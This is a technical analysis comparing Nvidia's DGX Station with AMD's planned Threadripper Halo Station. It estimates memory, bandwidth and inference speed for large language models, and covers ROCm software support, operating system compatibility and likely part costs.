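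Turland says people who run models at home often object that they could buy four to eight RTX PRO 6000 cards instead. Four cards would have 384 GB of accelerator memory, about 50% more than the DGX Station. If each ran its own copy of GPT-OSS-120B, together they could produce about 13,500 tokens per second with short prompts, compared with the DGX Station's 9,294. With long prompts, the DGX Station would be faster, producing 5,038 tokens per second compared with about 3,500 for the four cards. The cards could also draw 2,400 W, and they would have to exchange data over PCIe to run a model too large for one card.

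### Training and other published tests

*Putting the NVIDIA DGX Station to Work at Cornell* (Kabra) describes the machine in research use. Nvidia gave a group at Cornell University early access, and three researchers used the machine remotely for a month. One of them had it rewrite 1,000 web documents with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was 5.7 times as fast as one Nvidia A100, an accelerator from 2020, and 2.6 times as fast as four. The four A100s were only about 2.2 times as fast as one, which shows how much speed a workload can lose when it is split across several accelerators.

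Memory mattered more for training. Kabra was using reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring many of its own answers. A server with four Nvidia H100 accelerators ran out of memory when training a 4-billion-parameter model on more than 8 questions at a time with 4 answers each. The DGX Station handled 32 questions with 16 answers each. Training a much smaller model took about a third as many accelerator-hours on the DGX Station as on the server, partly because the DGX Station didn't have to exchange data between accelerators. The group moved its longest runs to a university cluster once the method worked.

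Turland also reports that Snowflake used one DGX Station to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on texts of 136,000 tokens. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training a model of this size takes 512 GB, twice what the accelerator holds. Snowflake kept the optimizer's running averages in system memory. Coherent memory seems better suited to storing data like this, which is needed only occasionally, than to running a model too large for the accelerator, which requires constantly fetching weights from system memory.

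More recent tests add little. ASUS reports about 864 output tokens per second from its version with a "massive" Qwen model, but this figure is hard to interpret without the model's size and the number of users. Udinmwen (2026), in *Asus built a desktop so extreme it barely feels like one*, relays a favourable review of the same machine and writes that it keeps hundreds of agents responsive at once. StorageReview's results make that plausible for a model that fits easily in accelerator memory, but very unlikely for GLM-5.2, which ran out of that memory at 32 short conversations.

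### Who should buy one

StorageReview calls the XpertStation "the most capable workstation we have ever reviewed" but recommends it to a fairly narrow group. The case is strongest for developers who write kernels for Nvidia's current data-centre chips, because they need the actual chip to measure and tune their programs and otherwise have to book time on a shared server. StorageReview also recommends it to robotics groups and to teams that develop software for running AI models.

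Such teams can split the B300 into up to seven parts, each with its own share of memory and computing power. StorageReview divided it into three and used them to test software written for several accelerators. This is convenient for finding errors, but it can't show how fast the software would run on separate accelerators.

For most other buyers, StorageReview considers the argument "pretty limited". Some development tools don't run on Arm processors, and a workstation with one RTX PRO 6000 costs far less and can serve a single user whose models fit in 96 GB. StorageReview thinks one or two DGX Stations per team make sense. Four would cost nearly as much as a server with eight B300 accelerators, each with more memory than the DGX Station's accelerator and direct links to the others.

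## AMD's comparison claims checked, and the speed to expect

AMD compares the DGX Station with a Halo Station that has four cards and as much system memory as the processor supports. That version would have much more memory than the DGX Station. The two-card machine Huynh showed has only slightly more, and it trails the DGX Station on some measures that AMD leaves out. Nobody has published a speed test of either Halo Station version, so every speed given for it in this section is an estimate.

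### Where "3.4 times the memory" comes from

ITPro reports AMD's claim that the Halo Station has 3.4 times the "total system memory" of the DGX Station. According to the footnote on AMD's product page, both figures combine accelerator and system memory:

2,576 GB ÷ 748 GB = 3.4

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on how much system memory the buyer installs. With 512 GB, the amount AMD used in its processor tests, the ratio falls to 1.5. A two-card machine with 512 GB would have 7% more memory than the DGX Station.

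AMD gets its 16.4 TB/s figure by adding up the bandwidth of all the memory in the system. The same calculation gives 7.5 TB/s for the DGX Station. The table below lists the two kinds of memory separately, and its "delivered" row compares AMD's own estimate with the read speed StorageReview measured.

| | Four cards | Two cards | DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined memory, with 2 TB installed | 2,576 GB | 2,288 GB | 748 GB |
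| Accelerator memory | 576 GB | 288 GB | 252 GB |
| Accelerator bandwidth, rated | 16 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 7.1 TB/s |
| Accelerator bandwidth, delivered | 14.4 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s | 6.9 TB/s |
| System memory to accelerators, rated | 256 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 396 GB/s |

Four cards have 2.3 times the DGX Station's accelerator memory and about the same lead in bandwidth. With two cards, the lead shrinks to 14% in memory and 13% in rated bandwidth, or 5% in delivered bandwidth. AMD's comparison omits the last row, which shows that the DGX Station can move data from system memory to its accelerator three times as fast as the two-card machine. This matters as soon as a model no longer fits in accelerator memory.

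The four-card machine would also draw nearly twice as much power as a DGX Station. Two linked DGX Stations would have 504 GB of accelerator memory, and the four-card machine would again have 14% more.

### Comparing 4-bit computing speed

Four MI350P cards have a 4-bit peak of 18.4 PFLOPS, 23% more than the DGX Station's 15 PFLOPS without sparsity. Two cards peak at 9.2 PFLOPS, 39% less than the DGX Station. Nvidia's headline figure of 20 PFLOPS includes sparsity, and AMD lists no sparse rate for MXFP4 to compare with it.

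These are the speeds AMD expects in practice and the ones StorageReview measured, in TFLOPS:

| Format | Four cards, AMD's estimate | Two cards, AMD's estimate | DGX Station, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,852 | 1,426 | 1,967 |
| FP8 | 6,116 | 3,058 | 3,909 |
| 4-bit | 9,196 | 4,598 | 6,134 |

On these numbers, four cards are about 1.5 times as fast as the DGX Station in every format, and two cards reach about three quarters of its speed. The comparison is rough because it sets StorageReview's best measured results against AMD's preliminary single-card estimates, multiplied by the number of cards. That multiplication assumes the cards never wait for one another.

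Huynh's "most powerful workstation in the world" therefore does not describe the two-card machine on stage, at least for AI arithmetic. The phrase fits better for scientific simulations that need 64-bit numbers, where a single MI350P's peak speed is 28 times the B300's.

### What GLM-5.2 reads for each token

The maximum decode speed is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token, so it depends on the model. GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because StorageReview ran it on the DGX Station and AMD has published 4-bit versions for its own accelerators.

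The model has 753 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, those 40 billion would take 20 GB. They actually take more than twice that, because NVIDIA (2026) quantized only the experts that the routing component chooses between, and a large share of the active weights lies outside them.

The exact amount follows from the model's dimensions, which SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI chips, lists in its overview of GLM-5.2. Each expert consists of three tables of 6,144 × 2,048 numbers, or 37.7 million weights. The model has 75 layers with experts and selects eight in each:

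75 layers × 8 experts × 37.7 million = 22.6 billion weights

Each of these layers also has a shared expert that handles every token. The same calculation for the other parts gives a total of 40.3 billion, which agrees with the published 40 billion.

| Part | Active weights | NVIDIA's version | AMD's version | AMD's, with 8-bit attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts | 22.6 billion | 12.7 GB | 12.0 GB | 12.0 GB |
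| Shared experts | 2.8 billion | 5.7 GB | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Attention | 13.1 billion | 26.1 GB | 26.1 GB | 13.1 GB |
| Other parts | 1.7 billion | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Read per token | 40.3 billion | 48 GB | 43 GB | 29 GB |

Attention accounts for less than 2% of the model's weights but more than half of the data the first two versions read. AMD (2026) also stores the shared experts in 4 bits, which saves a little. A second version from AMD (2026) halves the attention weights, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, drops from 69.5 to 68.4.

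The table leaves out reads from the KV cache. GLM-5.2 attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens per layer, so these reads add less than 0.2 GB per generated token, plus a small index that grows with the text.

### The DGX Station, estimated and measured

StorageReview lists NVIDIA's version at 433 GB, with 216 GB of experts in system memory. These figures are probably in gibibytes, because the weights add up to 465 GB, which is 433 GiB. In decimal gigabytes, 232 GB of the model sat in system memory, or 57% of the experts that the routing component selects from.

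If every expert is equally likely to be chosen, each token reads 57% of its 12.7 GB of selected experts from system memory and everything else from accelerator memory. At StorageReview's measured bandwidths:

7.2 GB ÷ 390 GB/s + 40.8 GB ÷ 6,875 GB/s = 18.6 ms + 5.9 ms = 24.5 ms

The maximum speed is therefore about 41 tokens per second. Reading the 15% of the data held in system memory takes three quarters of the time.

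StorageReview measured 36 tokens per second, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the reviewers used speculative decoding. The guessed tokens can select different experts, which the accelerator then has to fetch as well, as *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) quotes a formula for the number of different experts that a pass needs in each layer, if every token chooses at random:

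different experts = N × (1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ)

Here N is the number of experts in the layer, m is the number each token selects, and n is the number of tokens checked together. GLM-5.2 selects 8 of 256. If a pass checks three guesses plus the ordinary next token, n is 4 and the pass needs about 30.5 experts per layer, 3.8 times as many as for one token. It reads 27.7 GB from system memory and 56 GB from accelerator memory, which takes 79 milliseconds. At three tokens per pass, this gives 38 tokens per second, close to the measured 36.

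The match is partly luck. StorageReview set an "acceptance length" of three, which may or may not include the token the main model adds itself. In *Forced acceptance length*, AMD's guide to its own server software, the figure does include that token. If StorageReview's figure does not, each pass produced four tokens and the estimate rises to 50. Tokens also aren't routed to experts at random. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, tested ten models and found that neighbouring tokens share experts, so a pass reads less than the formula predicts, which would also raise the estimate.

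The method also works for 32 users. Each pass checks 128 tokens across all users and needs 98% of the experts. The estimated total is 156 tokens per second, and StorageReview measured 139.

For a model that depends heavily on system memory, the real speed was 70 to 95% of the calculated limit. The calculation is much less reliable when the whole model is in accelerator memory, because fixed delays take up more of each pass. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached only about 27% of its limit in that case.

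Speculative decoding may not have sped up GLM-5.2. By these estimates, the DGX Station would run it at 41 tokens per second without guesses and 38 with them, even if the software accepted enough guesses to produce three tokens per pass. Z.ai, the model's developer, reports an average of up to 5.47 tokens per pass in its tests, so three is plausible.

### The two-card machine

AMD's version of GLM-5.2 takes up about 438 GB, including a 20 GB component used only for speculative decoding. Two cards can hold about 258 GB of weights after the software reserves memory for the cache and working space. Without the speculative decoding component, that leaves 160 GB in system memory, or 42% of the selectable experts, a smaller share than on the DGX Station.

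The link is the problem. At 55 GB/s per card, the higher of the two PCIe speeds measured on comparable machines, two cards together fetch 110 GB per second:

5.0 GB ÷ 110 GB/s + 38.2 GB ÷ 7,200 GB/s = 45.5 ms + 5.3 ms = 51 ms

This gives an estimated ceiling of 20 tokens per second, half the DGX Station's. At 28 GB/s per card, the ceiling would be about 11. Storing attention in 8 bits would raise it only from 20 to 22, because most of the time is spent transferring experts over PCIe.

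The processor can avoid most of the traffic over the link by doing the calculations for the offloaded experts itself, reading them from system memory at up to 410 GB/s and exchanging only short lists of numbers with the cards. Reading 5 GB would then take 12 milliseconds instead of 45, and the estimated ceiling would rise to 57 tokens per second, above the DGX Station's 41. A real program would fall short of this, because the processor would have to sustain its full memory bandwidth and the cards would have to wait for it at most layers. This method would also do little to speed up long prompts, which need far more arithmetic than a processor can do quickly. Whether the two-card machine is slower than the DGX Station on large models therefore depends a good deal on software.

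### The four-card machine

Four cards can hold all of GLM-5.2 in accelerator memory. Reading 43 GB at AMD's delivered bandwidth takes 3.0 milliseconds, so the estimated ceiling is about 330 tokens per second, eight times the DGX Station's.

The machine won't reach that speed for a single user. With tensor parallelism, the cards exchange results 156 times per token. At 11 to 30 microseconds each, these exchanges add 1.7 to 4.7 milliseconds per token and lower the estimate to between 130 and 210 tokens per second. Other fixed delays slow it further. On the DGX Station, each DeepSeek V4 Flash token took about 4.9 milliseconds longer than reading its weights required. Adding the same delay here lowers the estimate to between 80 and 105 tokens per second.

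The version with 8-bit attention would raise the ceiling by half, to about 495, but this final estimate by only a tenth or so.

A measurement on stronger AMD hardware suggests that even 80 tokens per second could be optimistic. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports 78.9 tokens per second per user in March 2026, with few users at a time. Kimi K2.5 has fewer active weights than GLM-5.2, and the MI355X has direct links between accelerators and twice the MI350P's memory bandwidth. Kimi K2.5 needs about three MI355Xs, which together could read its active weights more than 375 times per second even at 16 bits per weight. Much of the shortfall came from software, which AMD has kept improving.

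| GLM-5.2, one user | Four cards | Two cards | DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in system memory | None | 160 GB | 232 GB |
| Read from accelerator memory, per token | 43 GB | 38 GB | 41 GB |
| Read from system memory, per token | None | 5.0 GB | 7.2 GB |
| Calculated ceiling, tokens/s | 330 | 20 | 41 |
| Speed to expect, tokens/s | 80–105 (estimate) | 10–20 (estimate) | 36 (measured, with speculative decoding) |

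The four-card machine's lead should grow with more users. The same calculation gives a total of about 1,100 tokens per second for 32 users without speculative decoding. Even a third of that would be well above the DGX Station's 139.

### Which machine suits which size of model

For a single user, the DGX Station's one large accelerator has the advantage on models that fit in its memory, up to about 235 GB of weights. Four cards read weights twice as fast but lose time exchanging data. For a 60-layer model with 120 exchanges per token, the break-even point is between 17 and 47 GB of weights read per token, depending on the delay per exchange. DeepSeek V4 Flash requires at most 13 GB per token, so it should run faster on the DGX Station. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token requires 70 GB at 8 bits, so it should run faster on four cards. Two cards would almost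 never have enough extra bandwidth to make up for the time lost on exchanges.

If the model fits on one MI350P, four cards each running a separate copy would together have about 1.5 times the DGX Station's delivered computing speed and 2.1 times its bandwidth. For a group of users, they could produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much text in total. This estimate assumes that software uses AMD's cards as efficiently as Nvidia's.

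Models between about 235 and 258 GB fit in the two-card machine's accelerator memory but not in the DGX Station's. Larger models exceed the accelerator memory of both machines, and by about 267 GB the DGX Station's faster link makes up for its smaller memory. Above that size, the two-card machine falls further behind as models grow, unless the processor runs the offloaded experts.

From there up to about 515 GB, the four-card machine should be clearly faster, because only it holds the whole model in fast memory. Tencent Hy4, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fall in this range, although V4.1 Flash needs its lookup tables in system memory.

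The four-card machine should still be faster on Kimi K2.6, but by less. It would have to offload about an eighth of the weights to system memory, compared with about 60% for the DGX Station. If Kimi reads about as many gigabytes of experts per token as GLM-5.2, reading the offloaded part would take roughly 7 milliseconds per token on four cards and 20 on the DGX Station.

Kimi K3, at 1,560 GB, is too large for even two linked DGX Stations. A four-card Halo Station with 2 TB of system memory could load it, but two thirds of the weights would have to stay in system memory. With 104 billion active weights, the model would run at an estimated speed of about 6 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than five minutes.

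## Software: what runs on AMD accelerators

The speed estimates for the Halo Station assume that software uses its cards efficiently. Most AI programs were first written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, a largely open-source collection of drivers, compilers and libraries. The most widely used AI programs now run on both. In 2026, software updates repeatedly made the same AMD hardware several times faster, so a benchmark can go out of date within weeks.

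### From a request to the card

Coding agents and similar applications that run on Nvidia machines also run unchanged on the Halo Station. They send text through a standard web API to a serving program, usually vLLM or SGLang, and receive text back, so their code doesn't depend on which company made the card.

The serving program prepares the request and runs the model through PyTorch, a framework in which developers describe a model's layers in Python. The ROCm version of PyTorch keeps "cuda" as the device name, so many scripts written for Nvidia cards run without changes.

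PyTorch and the serving program pass calculations to libraries. hipBLASLt multiplies matrices, RCCL exchanges data between cards, and AITER supplies hand-tuned kernels for attention and mixture-of-experts layers. A component called HIP then launches the kernels on the card through the Linux driver.

| Layer | On Nvidia cards | On AMD cards | Does existing CUDA work carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
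| Application | Any program that sends requests | The same | Yes |
| Serving program | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | Yes, except for TensorRT-LLM |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch for ROCm | Usually |
| Libraries | cuBLASLt, cuSPARSE, NCCL | hipBLASLt, hipSPARSE, RCCL | Mostly, with some gaps |
| Custom kernels | CUDA code | HIP code | After translation or rewriting |

HIP is also a programming language that closely resembles CUDA. For example, the command that reserves accelerator memory is cudaMalloc in CUDA and hipMalloc in HIP. A tool called HIPIFY makes such replacements automatically, and the developer then compiles the program for AMD's chips.

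Code that depends on the details of Nvidia's hardware takes more work to move to AMD. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while Instinct accelerators use groups of 64. A kernel that adds up one number from each thread in a group can give a wrong total on an Instinct accelerator if it assumes the group has 32 threads. Developers also have to rewrite kernels that use Nvidia's own matrix instructions. Triton, a language that compiles the same kernel for both makers' chips, avoids much of this work, but its kernels may run slower than hand-tuned ones.

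The libraries don't match completely either. AMD's July 2026 announcement *ROCm 7.14* describes additions that close gaps with CUDA, including support for a storage format for sparse matrices (tables made up mostly of zeros) that Nvidia's library already handled. Someone who only wants to run a popular language model is unlikely to notice such gaps, but a researcher with years of custom CUDA code might.

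### How one kernel held back a trillion-parameter model

On 1 March 2026, SemiAnalysis measured 6.6 tokens per second per user for Kimi K2.5 on AMD's MI355X with four simultaneous requests. By 26 March, the same test on the same hardware reached 78.9 tokens per second, twelve times as fast.

SemiAnalysis traced much of the problem to how vLLM chose its attention kernel. Kimi's attention consists of 64 parallel calculations, called heads, which tensor parallelism divides among the accelerators. With eight accelerators, each handles eight heads. AITER's fast kernel accepted only 16 or 128 heads, so vLLM used a slower general-purpose kernel. The fix repeats the eight heads to fill 16 places, which adds some unnecessary work but lets vLLM use the fast kernel. AMD's tuning of other kernels also contributed to the gain.

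The headline gain of 7.7 times is for the highest output per accelerator, which rose from 349 to 2,687 tokens per second. But the first figure comes from a model split across eight accelerators and the second from a model split across four. With eight accelerators on both dates and 64 simultaneous requests, the gain was 4.7 times.

A four-card Halo Station would have avoided this fault, because each card would handle 16 heads. With two cards, each would handle 32, which the kernel also rejected before the update. An owner could therefore see a large difference in speed between the two versions that isn't caused by the cards themselves.

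SemiAnalysis has recorded other large gains on the MI355X. Its *InferenceX Research* lists a rise from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per accelerator for Qwen3.5 between February and May. SemiAnalysis also reports a 110.5-fold increase for DeepSeek V4-Pro in 26 days, though a gain that large mostly shows how poorly the first version ran.

StorageReview's *AMD ROCm 10 Arrives With ROCm.AI GA* reports that AMD measured an average 3.3-fold speedup over ROCm 7 when running models on ROCm 10, released in August. But AMD also changed the serving software in some of these tests. The Kimi comparison went from vLLM 0.16 to 0.22, a period that includes the March fix. For GLM-5, AMD switched from SGLang to ATOM, its own serving program, in a package labelled ROCm 7.2.2. Someone already using recent serving software should not expect another 3.3-fold gain from installing ROCm 10.

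### Settings that differ from model to model

*Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs* (Georgiou, 2026) tested four models with 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters on a server with eight MI325X accelerators, the generation before the MI350 series. The server completed all 17,406 requests in the stress tests, with up to 1,000 simultaneous users. But each model needed different settings to run well.

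DeepSeek V3.2 needed AITER to run at a competitive speed, but crashed with a memory error unless the operator turned off one of AITER's options. Kimi K2.5 ran only with AITER turned off completely, partly because AITER called for MXFP4 arithmetic, which the MI325X doesn't support. The Halo Station's MI350P does support it, so that part of the problem should not occur there.

Georgiou also ran Llama 3.1 405B with and without AITER, restarting the server five times in each case. AITER raised output by only 3 to 5% under heavy load, and the results varied 2 to 16 times as much between runs as without it. Llama uses all its weights for every token and has an older type of attention. AITER's large gains seem limited to mixture-of-experts layers and the compressed attention in DeepSeek and Kimi models.

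In Georgiou's tests, vLLM 0.14.1 could move the KV caches of Llama and Qwen out of accelerator memory, but it failed with an error for DeepSeek and Kimi. Later versions may have fixed the problem. A buyer who plans to keep waiting agents' caches in the Halo Station's system memory should check that this works with the intended model.

Using fewer bits doesn't always make a model faster. In March 2026, StorageReview's *Supermicro JumpStart Review* tested a server with eight MI350X accelerators. Qwen3 Coder 30B produced 34,981 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 25,929 with 8-bit weights, although the 8-bit version reads about half as much data. The 8-bit version of Mistral Small was a third faster than the 16-bit one with 256 simultaneous requests, but slower with one. Kernel quality is a likely reason, and converting numbers between formats also takes time.

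### AMD against Nvidia's B200

In *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform*, Lewis, Fellows and Moccari (2026) compared the two accelerators for the research firm Signal65 in June and July. They rented servers with eight accelerators of each type, but each copy of a model used only one to four. The table shows the MI355X's output divided by the B200's, counting both prompt and answer tokens.

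| Model | Accelerators per copy | Software on AMD / Nvidia | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | ATOM / TensorRT-LLM | 1.30 | 1.10–2.25 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1, 2 or 4 | vLLM / vLLM | 1.27 | 1.06–2.54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | vLLM / vLLM | 0.86 | 0.76–1.96 |

AMD's MI355X was faster than Nvidia's B200 on the two smaller models, while the B200 had a median lead of 17% on Kimi. The MI355X overtook the B200 on Kimi when serving many users with long texts, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to the MI355X's larger memory. A single MI350P in the Halo Station would not have this advantage, because it has less memory than the DGX Station's accelerator.

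For Kimi, the AMD server ran a development build of vLLM 0.23.1, while the Nvidia server ran the older version 0.21.0. The software is changing so quickly that a difference of two versions could matter, and Nvidia's lead might have been larger with the newer one.

According to the cover, Signal65 produced the report "in partnership with" another organisation, but the text does not name that organisation or say who paid for the work. TensorWave, a cloud company that specialises in AMD hardware, provided the AMD accelerators. Signal65 also says it provides research and consulting to companies mentioned in the report. These connections are a reason for caution, although Signal65 published its detailed results, including those where Nvidia won.

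SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI chips, names no outside sponsor for its Kimi test. Georgiou gives a contact address at a company called NCA-IT, not at AMD or Nvidia.

A later test is closer to the work AMD intends for the Halo Station. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* replays real sessions of coding agents, with a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of 413. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X running SGLang matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar. Then updates to vLLM from Nvidia and the company Inferact put the B200 ahead. The B200 running SGLang and Nvidia's newer B300 running vLLM were already beating the MI355X.

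ATOM often gives AMD's best results. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, the MI355X with ATOM delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, when responses took between 40 and 60 seconds. But most AI laboratories don't want to depend on ATOM, according to SemiAnalysis, and vLLM on a single AMD server is still slower. A Halo Station owner might be more willing to use ATOM for one popular model, but would then have to wait for AMD to add support for others.

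AMD's software seems to be becoming more reliable. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. By July 2026, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, saw "a great chance of success" if AMD solved problems with producing its new server racks and testing its software. Developers can't add a change to vLLM until it passes a set of mandatory tests. AMD had aimed to cover at least 90% as many of these tests as CUDA by July, but it missed the target after management moved test machines away from the vLLM team.

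### What carries over to the MI350P

The MI350P has the same instruction set as the MI350X and MI355X, and AMD's ready-made vLLM packages support all three, according to the *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes*. A better attention kernel for the larger accelerators should therefore help the Halo Station too. The kernel may still need retuning, because settings that spread work over 256 compute units won't necessarily suit the MI350P's 128.

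Results from models that fit on one accelerator transfer most easily. Signal65's GPT-OSS-120B test is a good example because the copies of the model never had to exchange data. An MI350P has half the compute units and memory bandwidth of an MI355X, so it should produce roughly half the output under heavy load, or less if the KV cache fills its smaller memory.

Models that span several accelerators are harder to judge. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* lists 538 GB/s of direct-link bandwidth per accelerator, in a design that connects each one to seven others. A model on four accelerators uses three of those seven links:

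538 GB/s × 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 231 GB/s

This is four to eight times the 28 to 55 GB/s that the Halo Station's cards will probably reach over PCIe. Slower exchanges would hurt long prompts most, and these dominate the AgentX test. Software for exchanging data is also less likely to carry over than attention kernels, because methods designed for direct links may be slow or unavailable over PCIe. AMD has some experience with multi-card workstations, having validated systems with two, four and eight Radeon AI PRO cards with ROCm 7.14.

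One of the main criticisms of AMD's software matters less for a workstation. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) compared AMD and Nvidia accelerators across many ways of serving models. According to jianyuh's notes on the article, AMD's optimisations worked well separately but very poorly together. The combination was 4-bit weights, separate accelerators for prompts and answers, and experts spread over many accelerators. A cluster benefits from all three, but a machine with two or four cards would often use only 4-bit weights and tensor parallelism. SemiAnalysis found in August that the MI355X compared best with Nvidia's accelerators in such simple setups.

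Software support for the Halo Station could weaken as the machine ages after its release in 2027. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD's next large accelerator, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set and needs its own kernels, while Nvidia's next generation stays close to the Blackwell design used in the DGX Station. AMD's developers will therefore have to divide their time between two sets of kernels. Older accelerators can end up without tuned kernels for some models. SemiAnalysis reports that this is partly why Nvidia's older Hopper accelerators run Kimi K3 poorly.

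### An x86 or an Arm processor

The Halo Station's Threadripper runs programs compiled for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and workstations. AMD tested the processor with engineering programs such as SolidWorks and Revit, the video editors Premiere Pro and DaVinci Resolve, and the mathematics program MATLAB. An engineer could therefore prepare a simulation in familiar software and run an AI model on the same machine. The DGX Station's Arm processor can't run x86 programs directly, so some tools won't work on it.

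This advantage is smaller than it first appears, because AMD ran those tests on Windows 11 and the accelerators need Linux. MATLAB and DaVinci Resolve have Linux versions, but SolidWorks and Revit do not. Users of those two programs would have to restart in Windows, where they could not use the accelerators, or run one of the operating systems in a virtual machine.

The DGX Station's Arm processor can be an advantage for developers who already use Nvidia's data-centre systems. Large systems such as the GB300 NVL72 also combine Grace processors with Blackwell accelerators, so a developer can build a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, on a DGX Station and run it on those systems without recompiling it. However, many other Nvidia servers have x86 processors, and a container built only for Arm would have to be rebuilt for them.

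AMD can offer a similar path. The MI350X server that StorageReview tested has two AMD x86 processors, so a container from a Halo Station should run on it unchanged, although its settings might need tuning for the larger accelerators. Finding such a server may be harder, because Lewis and colleagues note that fewer cloud companies rent out the MI355X than the B200. A team whose other machines all use CUDA would still have to move its kernels to ROCm.

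### Which operating systems work

The MI350P already has full software support on Linux. AMD's *ROCm 7.13* added support for the card in May 2026, and version 7.14 made it ready for production use in July. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) describe a later update, dated 5 October.

| ROCm version | Added for the MI350P |
|---|---|
| 7.13 | First support and ready-made vLLM packages |
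| 7.14 | Production support; Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.8, SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7 and 16, Debian 13 |
| 10.1 | Ubuntu 24.04.5 and 26.04.1; sharing a card between virtual machines under VMware ESXi 9.1 |

AMD's accelerator software requires compatible versions of the operating system, driver and firmware, but it doesn't require a server case. A workstation owner without an administrator may find it easiest to install a tested combination and update all three together.

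AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026), from its development documentation, lists Windows 11 for Radeon cards and Ryzen processors but only Linux for Instinct accelerators. Running Linux inside Windows through Microsoft's WSL2 would not solve this because, according to AMD, WSL2 reaches the card through the Windows driver. A virtual machine with direct access to the cards could work, but Puget had trouble with tensor parallelism in one, which is a reason to test this setup first.

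AMD has not said which operating system or ROCm version the Halo Station will use. ServeTheHome's *AMD Announces Threadripper Halo Station* describes Linux as a reasonable bet but does not rule out Windows, partly because Microsoft appeared in the same keynote. Microsoft presented Project Zenith there, a collection of developer tools that will come preinstalled on the smaller Ryzen AI Halo. AMD sells that computer with either Windows or Linux, and ROCm already supports its Ryzen chip on both. To offer the same choice on the Halo Station, however, AMD would first have to bring its Instinct software to Windows.

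## What it may cost, and when owning beats renting

AMD gave no price when it unveiled the Halo Station, so any estimate has to start from the parts. The processor has an official price, but prices for the accelerator cards and system memory vary so much that the main parts of a two-card machine could cost anywhere from $70,000 to more than $350,000. Whether buying the machine would save money compared with renting in the cloud depends mostly on how many hours a day it is in use.

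### Rebuilding the press estimates

Tom's Hardware expects the processor, two cards and memory to cost over $100,000 together, and a better-equipped machine to "very easily" pass $150,000. The article's subheading puts the price at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which is more than the text supports. *AMD Threadripper Halo Station is probably the world's most expensive desktop PC* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives about $150,000 for a fully equipped machine, citing unnamed industry estimates.

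The lower figure is easy to reproduce with 2 TB of system memory at $50,000 and cards at $20,000 each:

two cards: $11,700 + 2 × $20,000 + $50,000 = $101,700

four cards: $11,700 + 4 × $20,000 + $50,000 = $141,700

Only the first number in each sum is firm. AMD's official price for the Threadripper PRO 9995WX is $11,699, according to KitGuru's *AMD reveals Ryzen Threadripper Pro 9000WX specs and pricing*.

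The figure of $20,000 per card is little more than a guess. Connection, an American reseller, lists the MI350P under Hewlett Packard Enterprise's brand at $96,869.84 and has none in stock. Some complete DGX Stations are priced close to that, and the card has 57% of a DGX Station's accelerator memory. Few people may pay this much, because large customers often negotiate big discounts on server parts and a workstation maker would probably buy directly from AMD. But the listing suggests that $20,000 could be far too low. Prices of AMD's accelerators have also changed quickly. Wccftech's *AMD Reportedly Hikes the Price of Its Instinct MI350 AI Accelerator* (2025) cites the bank HSBC for a 70% increase in the price of the full-size MI350.

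### Why memory takes such a large share

In July 2025, Justine (2025) paid $2,776 for 512 GB of server memory in eight 64 GB modules, about a quarter of the price of a 96-core Threadripper (*Threadripper Pro Buying Guide*). A year later, the same amount of slightly faster memory cost about $18,400, based on the $9,198.99 price of a 256 GB kit in Best Buy's *V-color* listing.

The cause is a memory shortage that began in late 2025. Memory makers divide their production among ordinary server modules, the HBM in AI accelerators, and SOCAMM, a compact type of module used in AI computers. The *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, explains that HBM and SOCAMM are taking a growing share of wafers and tightening the supply of server modules. Both workstations add to this competition, since the MI350P and the B300 use HBM and the DGX Station's system memory consists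 of four SOCAMM modules.

Large customers usually buy memory at contract prices agreed in advance. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by more than 60% in the first quarter of 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*. Increases then slowed, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13 to 18% for conventional memory in the third quarter. *Refurbished DDR4 Server Memory* (Protasov, 2026) puts the contract price of a 64 GB module at about $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and over $900 a year later. Protasov writes for a company that sells used memory as an alternative, but the figure agrees with other market data.

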